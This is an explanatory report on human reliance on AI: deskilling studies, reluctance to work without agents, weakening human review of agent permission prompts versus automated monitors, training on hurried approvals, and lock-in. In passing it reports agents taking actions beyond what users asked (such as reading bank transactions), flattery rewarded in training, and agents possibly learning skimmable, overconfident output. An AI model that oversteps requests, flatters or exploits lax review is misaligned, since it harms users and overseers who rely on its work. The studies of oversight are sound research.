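Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics in Poland that in late 2021 introduced AI for spotting growths. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their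 detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study is observational and had no comparison group of doctors who continued without AI over the same months, so other changes at the clinics could have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower.

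The researchers could not adjust for everything. The doctors seem to have been much busier in the second period, which had 1,382 examinations, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths whether or not they had used AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

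In one of those letters, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors may have redirected their skill. If the AI reliably points out growths, a doctor can focus more on other tasks, such as getting a clear view of the whole bowel. They argue that this is safe only if hospitals preserve doctors' ability to work without AI, for instance through regular practice with it switched off.

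A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
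|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's rate afterward differed reliably from its rate before. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. This difference might reconcile the two studies. A doctor who had AI yesterday may still wait for its marker today, even though the AI is off. On this view, the Polish result reflects a habit that wears off once the AI is gone, rather than a lasting loss of skill. This habit would still harm patients at any clinic that uses AI only on some days.

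The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the three phases in the same order, so the less experienced doctors' improvement over time could hide a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may have paid little attention to it and had little opportunity to become dependent. Their results are also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

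*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, reports reassuring results over a longer period. A Japanese hospital installed AI in half its examination rooms and tracked detection for three years. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations but was not randomized, as *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes. Doctors could also have improved over the three years for other reasons.

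*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, points out that doctors in the rooms without AI found more of the large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Such distraction would be a fault in how people work with AI, not a loss of the ability to work without it, but a study that only counted adenomas would not reveal either problem in the most dangerous cases.

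Aviation has a longer history of automation. Trattner cites research showing that pilots in automated cockpits lose flying skills they rarely practice, especially mental ones such as navigating and remembering procedures. Experts can therefore lose skills to automation if they go long enough without practice. It is unclear from the colonoscopy studies whether doctors who still do part of their work unaided lose skills within a few months.

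### Unwilling or unable?

Some of the evidence about programmers comes from a study that didn't work as planned. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. It began a second study that August to see whether newer tools had changed this, and in February 2026 it explained why it didn't trust the new results.

The second study, described by METR (2026), had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned as "AI-disallowed". METR had also cut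 the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

The raw figures suggest that AI had begun to save time. Developers from the first study took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new developers took 4% less, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones on which developers expected AI to help most. It also had trouble measuring time, since some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

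Developers can be reluctant to work without AI even when they are still able to program. One developer told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours to do themselves. They expected to be able to do the work but objected to spending the extra 18 hours.

The opportunity cost of working by hand is whatever else a person could have done with the time, and it rises as agents improve, even if the person's skill stays the same. Suppose the developer values an hour of free time at $100 (an invented figure). At METR's original rate of $150, 18 extra hours of paid work would leave them $900 better off. At $50, they would be $900 worse off. The developer could therefore accept the first offer and refuse the second with no change in skill. A few years earlier, no agent could have done the job in two hours, so working by hand would not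 have taken those extra hours.

Some of the reluctance was a matter of taste. A developer from the first study hesitated to return because "I really like using AI!" Another compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who feel this way may still be able to program without AI, though perhaps less well than before. METR's report doesn't compare how quickly or how well the same people did similar tasks without AI before and after they got used to it, so we can't tell from it whether their skills have declined.

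Unwillingness can still turn reliance into dependence, but an employer can overcome it much faster than lost skill, by paying more or by insisting.

In a pilot for their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. They had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings to get a control group that followed the rules. Researchers who can't check for this will tend to underestimate the difference between working with AI and without it.

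Outages of coding agents could provide a natural test, as they did in customer support, but published measurements are hard to find. When Claude went down on February 24, 2026, users filed more than 4,700 error reports. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* quotes developers who called Claude essential to their work and a startup founder's estimate of the drop, which nobody measured. Even a 90% drop could happen without any loss of skill, if developers get ten times as much done with an agent as without one.

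Studies of government bans have the same problem. Researchers have used Italy's ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment, but *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that such studies compare having AI with not having it. To measure a change in skill, a study of an outage or a ban would have to compare people's unaided work with their work before they ever had AI, as the customer-support study did.

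### What the studies leave out

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less. Liu and colleagues' participants used AI for 10 to 15 minutes and took the test straight afterwards, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day or grown with daily use. Shen and Tamkin also gave their quiz immediately. Studies lasting months or years mostly concern school students, or doctors using a tool that does one narrow part of an examination.

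Nearly all the experiments also used chat assistants or simple hints rather than agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning, which is plausible but untested. They reason that even writing a question to a chatbot makes people think about the problem, and people need to ask an agent fewer questions.

Usage records alone don't show what people can do without AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, proposes linking the records, with people's consent, to independent tests of skill, and randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

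No study described here follows people who hand whole tasks to agents for months and then tests what they can still do without them. METR's experience suggests that such a study would be expensive, because participants would have to give up their agents at least some of the time. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. These would probably persuade more developers to work without AI for a while, but a short experiment can't reproduce the effects of a year of delegation.

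## What is lost when people check agents' work less closely?

A person who reviews an agent's work can catch mistakes before they do harm. The agent's maker can also use the reviewer's judgment to train a better version. In the login example, the developer who read the edit kept an unnecessary calculation out of the project and left a record of what a better answer looked like. If the developer had approved the edit unread, the calculation would have gone into the project, and the trace would have contained an approval instead of a correction.

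### Who stops more dangerous commands?

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Since August 14, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user has chosen otherwise. In this mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a second AI model reviews actions "instead of you". It allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

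Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change by reporting that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave the approval rate for prompts as 93%. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. The rate alone can't show that, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

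Anthropic also ran a direct test. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session a single permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.) The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
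|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone, so the testers' clicks added almost nothing to the automated check.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. We would still expect this drop if people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless.

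Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for hours without interruption. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command couldn't harm their work. A developer whose database was at risk would probably check more carefully. The comparison also omits how often each reviewer stopped a harmless command, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live business systems.

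Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

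People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. It was easier to stay alert because Yan described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were questionable, and the study took about 11 minutes. The two studies also tested different things, as Yan's included an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome and most participants approved.

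In a second group, a model approved eight of the harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These people had fewer decisions to make but blocked no more of the seven (53.9%). A third group set standing rules in advance. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, so its results are less reliable. Neither result is much evidence that people look harder at each prompt when they see fewer, at least over a few minutes.

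Over a working day, the number of permission requests probably matters more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that asking them to approve 500 actions a day can be less safe than asking them to approve five. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents, and a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

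### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", a problem that goes beyond tedious prompts. Users have to do their own work while judging each action the agent proposes, predicting its effects and keeping track of a changing plan. Agents also produce material faster than anyone can read it. Users therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

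Because users no longer do the work themselves, they also lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge called this the "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine becomes able to do more, its operator becomes less prepared for the rare failure that requires a person.

The evidence for lost attention is much stronger than the evidence for lost knowledge. In one study of colonoscopy, experienced doctors got worse at finding growths without AI, but in two others they did not. Anthropic's testers can't have forgotten what a dangerous command looks like during one session, so their results probably reflect boredom or low stakes. The right remedy depends on which was lost, since a break can restore attention but not expertise.

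Mitchell and colleagues want companies to take the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Agent makers could have users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. They could also group related actions for users to judge together and, at important moments, ask users what evidence would change their minds. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also stop rewarding sheer volume of output and assign approvals to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval.

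Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer notices, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A reviewer who misses several could take a break or retrain. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could misuse the results in performance reviews. They also note that users may dislike designs that stop them from relying too much on AI.

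They draw on earlier research into automation for their proposals, which they don't test on agents. Many of the proposals would also slow the work down. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

### Was routine approval ever real oversight?

Defenders of automatic approval can argue that people lose very little by it, because routine approval was never real oversight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that permission prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. If the command runs a script, for example, the prompt doesn't show what the script will do. A user who approves the command becomes responsible for the result without having much control over it.

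On this view, people should save their attention for plans and finished work, where the 39% rejection rate suggests that they use their judgment. They can't read everything anyway. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that makers design agents to confirm the goal and scope before starting, proceed freely with low-risk actions and ask about risky ones. The agents would also save checkpoints so that users could undo mistakes instead of having to catch them all in advance. Checkpoints work well for code but not for an email the agent has already sent. The same study found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most people don't make up for skipped approvals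 by checking later.

The reply is convincing for routine commands, but people may not use the attention they save to think independently about larger decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyze data with an AI agent and recommend whether to expand or end a policy. The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip the specialists didn't know about decided which option the agent would favor. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

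Afterwards, more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Following its advice wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were reasonable and the agent argued honestly for the one it favored. But if reviewers usually choose the option the agent favors, their review is a weak check on the agent.

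### How much an approval can teach

An approval is useful for training only if it reveals something about the quality of the work. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the amount we learn from the result of a fair coin toss. If people reject a share r of what they see, each yes-or-no decision carries at most

H = −r log₂(r) − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

If users reject 3% of commands and 39% of plans, a decision about a command can carry 0.19 bits of information and a decision about a plan 0.96 bits, about five times as much. The maker learns very little when a user approves a command, because it could already predict the approval.

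Users' decisions to approve or reject commands give this much information about quality only if they depend entirely on the quality of the work, and rubber-stamped decisions don't. Suppose 100 of 10,000 commands are bad. Users reject 14 of the bad commands, about the same share as Anthropic's testers stopped, and 287 good ones, perhaps because they misread them or changed their minds about the task. (Apart from the testers' rate, these numbers are invented.) The overall rejection rate is still 3%, but 95% of the rejected commands are good, and users approve 86 of the bad ones.

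Each decision then provides only about 0.0016 bits of information about whether the command was bad. A reviewer who was always right would provide about 50 times as much. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn against tools that learn a user's preferences from past approvals, because someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry.

The maker therefore loses very little training signal when an automated check replaces routine approvals. Users give much more useful feedback when they reject a plan, interrupt the agent or correct its work, especially if they explain why. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, so they may still provide plenty of this feedback.

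### Rarer but clearer verdicts

As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become "less frequent but also crisper". A user can judge a finished feature by trying it, but a single edit may look wrong only because the agent hasn't made the next one yet.

One accurate verdict on an agent's work can carry as much information as many less accurate ones. Suppose half of an agent's work is good. A verdict that is right 60% of the time carries 0.03 bits about the quality of the work, while one that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, about 18 times as much. If longer tasks improved users' verdicts by this much, the agent's maker would learn about as much from a verdict every three hours as it used to from one every ten minutes. Credit assignment, or working out which of the agent's actions led to the result, would still be harder.

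This benefit depends on users examining the finished work. When a delivery is due in three hours, one developer told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything." The developer just tests whether the result works and ships it. That kind of verdict comes no more often than a careful one and is much less informative, because it shows only that the code ran, which the agent could have found out by testing it.

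### How good-enough work becomes the target

If users accept work that is only good enough, they can train the agent to produce more of it. Suppose an agent can repair the login code in two ways. It can calculate the expiry date itself, which always runs but may give the wrong date later if the login service changes its rules. Or it can read the date from the service, which is better but fails one time in ten. Users accept 95% of the repairs that read the date successfully, so they accept the better method about 86% of the time.

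In an invented example, a careful reviewer accepts the agent's own calculation only 20% of the time, so training on approvals favors the better method. A hurried reviewer accepts it 90% of the time, so training slightly favors the worse method. Nobody has asked for worse code, and the hurried reviewer might well prefer the better method if they compared the two.

Mitchell and colleagues expect an agent trained on approvals given after little checking to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next review even weaker. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't measure it. The flattering GPT-4o update shows that training on users' approval can reward a fault, although users liked that fault and would miss the ones Mitchell and colleagues describe. Tencent's Echo is vulnerable to the same problem.

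Makers can protect themselves by comparing approvals with later evidence, such as whether the code caused a failure. Planted errors could also help, since a maker has reason to give more weight in training to approvals from users who catch most of them. Mitchell and colleagues accept training on users' preferences as part of an oversight system only if someone audits approvals against independent measures of how well people check.

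### People whose judgment is no longer independent

A user can study an agent's work closely and still add little if their judgment comes from the agent. In the experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues, a coin flip decided whether an agent favored the first option or the second, and specialists agreed with the agent 86% of the time in either case. If the agent's maker had trained on the specialists' choices, the data would have supported both preferences.

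Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish this problem from model collapse, in which models trained on machine-written text gradually lose information about the original human data. They doubt that a group unaffected by AI will remain available for comparison. Even if developers pay people to write something new, those people will have used AI.

In some experiments, AI improved individuals' stories or ideas but made them more alike across the group. If an agent also makes its users' judgments more alike, its maker could collect thousands of approvals that agree mainly because the agent influenced them all. Having so many approvals would make the maker too confident that the agent was right.

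Nobody has yet studied the complete loop, in which people's more uniform work trains the next model. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno don't think uniformity is inevitable, since people may use models that give different advice or distrust AI advice altogether. People's judgment can also improve as they become less independent. A programmer who learned a sound method from an agent may recognize good code more reliably, though they will be less likely to notice a flaw in that method. Some evidence, such as whether a program crashed, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

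### Does the improvement loop limit itself?

The improvement loop probably limits itself somewhat, but this is an inference from separate findings, because no study has measured the whole process. If people check a better agent's work less closely, each trace contains less useful judgment, so further use improves the agent more slowly. More delegation produces more traces, but if the number of traces doubles while the information in each halves, the maker learns no more than before.

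In the earlier invented example, the loop had a gain of 0.075. If weaker checking halved the effect of traces on quality, the gain would fall to about 0.04, and an initial 10% increase in delegation would grow to about 10.4% instead of 10.8%. Self-limitation makes little difference in a loop this weak, but it would matter much more if the true gain were close to 1.

When users check agents' work less closely, this slows only the improvement that depends on their judgment. Agents' makers can still learn from test suites, simulated tasks, paid experts and AI judges. An agent could therefore keep getting better at writing code that passes tests but improve slowly, if at all, at writing code that people can maintain.

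Instead of slowing down, the loop could also make the agent worse with use, if hurried approvals reward flawed work. Users wouldn't notice the decline, so they would have no reason to delegate less. The dependence loop doesn't slow down in a similar way, because people who stop checking an agent's work get even less practice at judging it.

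## What makes it hard to change agents or return to manual work?

A customer who leaves an agent's maker can usually keep text such as memories, instructions and old conversations, but has to rebuild much of what surrounded the agent. Going back to manual work can be harder. Even a company that can change suppliers may be unable to do without agents, because it no longer employs the people it would need. Both problems are forms of lock-in, in which switching costs (the money, time or quality lost in a change) keep people in an arrangement they would otherwise leave.

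The Pentagon has been through the first kind of change. In early March 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began a six-month phase-out. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* A source close to Palantir, the defense software company that hosted Anthropic's Claude on those networks, called swapping the models "simple".

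The work built around Claude was harder to replace. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its intelligence and targeting platform, and that developers could lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data. The head of one contractor said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to querying data by hand in Excel, and others stalled, hoping the dispute would end.

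A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic in September, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), the department by then expected to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic by October and was starting to use AI models tuned for the military. The department needed a direct order and about seven months to leave one supplier, and it kept using AI.

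### What a customer can take along

| What the customer has built up | Can they export it? | Does it work elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memories | Often, as text | Partly |
| Written instructions and skills | Yes, if they are files | Mostly, but automatic scripts need rewriting |
| Connected accounts | The connections, but not the permissions | Yes, if the new agent supports them and the user signs in again |
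| Tuned models | Only if the base model's weights are open | Only on the same base model |
| Logs | Usually the visible part | As background reading for the new agent |
| Staff habits | No | Some help and some mislead |

Stored memories discourage people from leaving a rival's agent, so agent makers have a reason to make importing those memories easy. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* provides a prompt that users paste into their old assistant to make it write out what it has stored about them. They then paste the answer into Claude's memory settings. Sanglaji's *Make the switch* describes similar Google tools for importing memories and chat histories on consumer accounts.

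This method doesn't need the old supplier's cooperation, but the old assistant may leave things out, and the user can't easily check. Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026), who work for the software company MacPaw, point out in *Memory Belongs to the User* that one product stores memory as free text, another as a web of linked facts and another as a chat log. They propose an open format, Portable Memory, which preserves any record that the receiving product can't interpret, although the new agent still couldn't use it. In July 2026, only MacPaw's product used the format, and at least two rival proposals existed. An open format does little for users until the big agent makers adopt the same one.

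Agents are harder to move than chatbots. *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026), from DTI, a group that works with technology companies on moving personal data between services, notes that chat histories are easy to locate, while the data that customizes an agent is richer and may sit in several places. Agents also differ in how they use skills. According to *What should survive when you change AI tools* (2026), OpenAI's Codex can pick a skill by matching its description to the task, while Claude Code has its own rules for finding and running skills. In the login example, another agent could read a note about checking whether a service already supplies a value, but it might not open the note at the right moment. A script that ran the login tests after every edit would probably need rewriting.

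Connections to other software are easier to move to a new agent if they use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving agents access to tools. Braindrip's *Memory Portability Across Harnesses*, an unsigned course page, recommends keeping memory in plain text files, making tools available through MCP, and assuming everything else will need rebuilding.

Logs omit some of the information the agent was using. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, by Mozilla AI, which is developing a competing open-source product, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all encrypt their models' reasoning. OpenAI can also compress a long session into a form that developers can send back but can't read. Keeping this hidden record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, from 13.3% to 38.3%. Mozilla AI's warning about lock-in matters mainly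 to customers who want to switch providers in the middle of a job. Losing the record could be serious for an agent three days into a project, but a developer who starts a new repair each morning would barely notice.

Staff also have to unlearn the habit of checking for the old agent's mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that people may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. The users who knew Claude's mistakes best and built the most around it have the most to relearn.

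### Improvements that stay in the supplier's model

Exporting data doesn't recover what a supplier has already trained into its model. The developer in the login example can keep the transcript in which they corrected the agent. If the supplier trained on that correction, the correction changed the model's weights very slightly, as did corrections from many other people. A new supplier's agent can read the transcript, but the new supplier doesn't get the changed weights or any benefit from the other customers' corrections.

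Even the principles in *AI & Data Portability*, from the portability advocate DTI, exclude training data and model weights. They cover personal data, including data used to customize a service. Nobody could separate one customer's contribution from the rest of the weights anyway. A company could train another model on its own exported traces, but few companies have anything close to the billions of tokens Cursor collects for each update.

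Customers who leave and regret it can come back to these pooled improvements, so leaving is hard mostly because of what the agent has learned about them individually. Oderinwale argues in *Automation’s appetite for human traces* that a tool stops being interchangeable once it has learned a user's habits. Some investors welcome this. Greylock's *RL in Real Life* describes tuning a product to each customer as a way to increase its "stickiness", and Activant Capital considers accumulated memory one of the last real switching costs in business software.

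### How much better a rival must be

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent saves a company 20 minutes per task at first. As it builds up notes on how the company works, the saving rises steadily to 30 minutes after 500 tasks and then stays there. A rival's agent would learn at the same pace and save *a* minutes more per task at every stage, but it would take 20 hours (1,200 minutes) to set up.

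On its first task, the rival lacks 10 minutes' worth of learning. That shortfall shrinks to zero over 500 tasks, so it averages 5 minutes, and the whole move costs

500 × 5 + 1,200 = 3,700 minutes

If the company will do another 2,000 tasks before it next considers moving, the rival has to be better by

a = 3,700 ÷ 2,000 = 1.85 minutes per task

That is 6% of the 30 minutes the current agent saves. But if the current supplier catches up after 500 tasks, *a* has to be 7.4 minutes, or 25% of that saving. So when agents improve quickly, customers have better agents to switch to, but less time to benefit from each one before their current supplier catches up.

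Short trials can also mislead. A rival agent that is better by 1.85 minutes per task saves only 21.85 minutes on its first task and doesn't save 30 minutes per task until it has done about 400. A company that tried it on 50 tasks would probably reject it, even though switching would save as much time as staying by the 2,000th task and more after that.

Importing memories helps a lot, even when much is lost in the transfer. If half the old agent's learning carries over, the rival starts 5 minutes behind instead of 10 and catches up after 250 tasks instead of 500. The time lost to relearning falls by three quarters, from 2,500 minutes to 625, and the rival needs to be better by only about 0.9 minutes.

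### Moving, or using several suppliers

Andrei Hagiu, whose models of learning from customers appear earlier, said in an interview with Boston University that products that learn from their users are harder to leave, but that agents may make it easier to use several platforms at once. Salesforce, which expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026, wants to be able to use several. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, has called for an "intermediary layer" that sends each request to an expensive or a cheap model as needed, according to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026).

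When a company uses several agents, each learns from fewer tasks and so saves less time. If the company in the example had split its first 500 tasks between two agents, each would have learned from 250 and would save 25 minutes per task instead of 30. Companies can avoid some of this loss by keeping the memory themselves. Activant Capital describes software that sits between the model and the customer's own database, selects information worth keeping from each exchange and stores it in that database.

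Individuals do switch AI services, sometimes for reasons unrelated to quality. DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) describes people choosing a service for its values, including in sudden reactions to news. Market shares are a poor guide to how often customers leave, because a supplier that keeps every customer can still lose share if new customers choose its competitors.

### What European law covers

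The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people take personal data they have provided to a company and have it sent directly to another company where that is technically feasible. European regulators count data that a company observes, such as a search history, as provided, but not what the company infers from it. The right therefore covers a user's conversations but perhaps not an agent's conclusion that the user prefers short answers. It doesn't cover a company's billing rules, which aren't personal data. DTI notes that direct transfers remain rare.

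The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is more useful to businesses. As adopted, it gives cloud customers the right to move after at most two months' notice, normally within a further 30 days. It also bans switching charges from January 2027. Customers can take the data they put in, the results they got out and the data their use generated, but not the provider's trade secrets. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing some of these rules, for example for custom-made services.

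The Data Act doesn't mention agents' memories or traces, but its wording seems broad enough to include both if an agent counts as a cloud service, as most software sold online does. The Act would not cover model weights, and a supplier could argue that encrypted reasoning is a trade secret. The right to a copy also doesn't guarantee that the copy will work in another agent.

Some groups want stronger rules. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, has asked the Commission to bring chatbots under the Digital Markets Act. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) proposes that leading assistants open their stored memories to rivals through MCP, much as open banking rules make banks share customers' data. These measures would mainly help people change suppliers and would not help a company that wanted to stop using agents.

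### How a company loses the way back

A company can cancel its agents at any time, but whether it can still do the work afterward depends on what else it changed while using them.

A company that uses agents may hire fewer junior staff. Oderinwale describes a deal in which Anthropic's engineers build agents for Goldman Sachs to do work that would normally go to first-year analysts. Analysts learn from this work, and some become the senior staff who can tell when it is wrong. A bank that hires fewer analysts saves money immediately but runs short of experienced people years later, and it can't easily hire replacements if other banks have done the same. Companies can use agents without cutting junior hiring, however. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that IBM is tripling its graduate hiring even though its HR agent answers 94% of queries.

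Companies also lose procedures that nobody wrote down. Experts told the Associated Press that companies often document tasks such as bookkeeping poorly (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*). After an experienced clerk leaves, the agent's instructions and logs may be the only description of the job. They could even be better than the description the company had before, if it keeps them, but Claude Code deletes its transcripts after 30 days by default. Logs also show what the agent did more reliably than why the company wants it done that way.

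In software, the company also has to maintain all the code its agents wrote. The programmer James Shore argues that people who write code twice as fast need to halve the cost of maintaining it, or they are trading "a temporary speed boost for permanent indenture". An invented example shows how this maintenance can keep a company from returning to manual work.

Suppose ten programmers work a total of 1,600 hours a month. Without agents, they spend 600 hours maintaining old code and 1,000 on new work. Agents then double their speed at everything, and after a few years the company has twice as much code. Maintenance still takes 600 hours, so nothing seems wrong. If the company gives up its agents, maintenance takes 1,200 hours and leaves only 400 for new work, less than half of what the programmers had before, even though they haven't lost any skill. If maintenance also takes a third longer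 because none of them wrote the code, it fills all 1,600 hours.

By then, managers will have promised customers new features at the agents' pace. They may also have rewritten jobs so that people mostly direct and review agents, as Meta's technology chief hopes to. People who took those jobs may never have done the underlying work, or may not want to do it. METR found that experienced developers were unwilling to do even half their tasks by hand for a study.

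### Companies that reversed course

Ford relied less on automation after its quality suffered. Over three years, it hired or promoted about 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly believed that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a good car. According to *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026), experienced staff had left before anyone built their knowledge into the systems, so the tools amplified weak inputs instead of catching design flaws.

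*Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the veterans now run weekly design reviews, train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality. Recalls had been costing it $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, but cars fail for many reasons, and Ford hasn't said how much of that cost came from its use of AI or how much the 350 engineers cost.

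Ford still uses AI to inspect parts, with more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants, and has not gone back to manual inspection. It was able to bring back experts it had lost because enough of them were still working, at suppliers or elsewhere. Finding experts would be harder if nobody had trained new ones for twenty years.

The payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer-service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive said that using a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far. Such reversals may be fairly common. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites some studies in which about a third of companies that replaced workers with AI had rehired some or regretted the decision. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester puts the share of employers with regrets at 55%.

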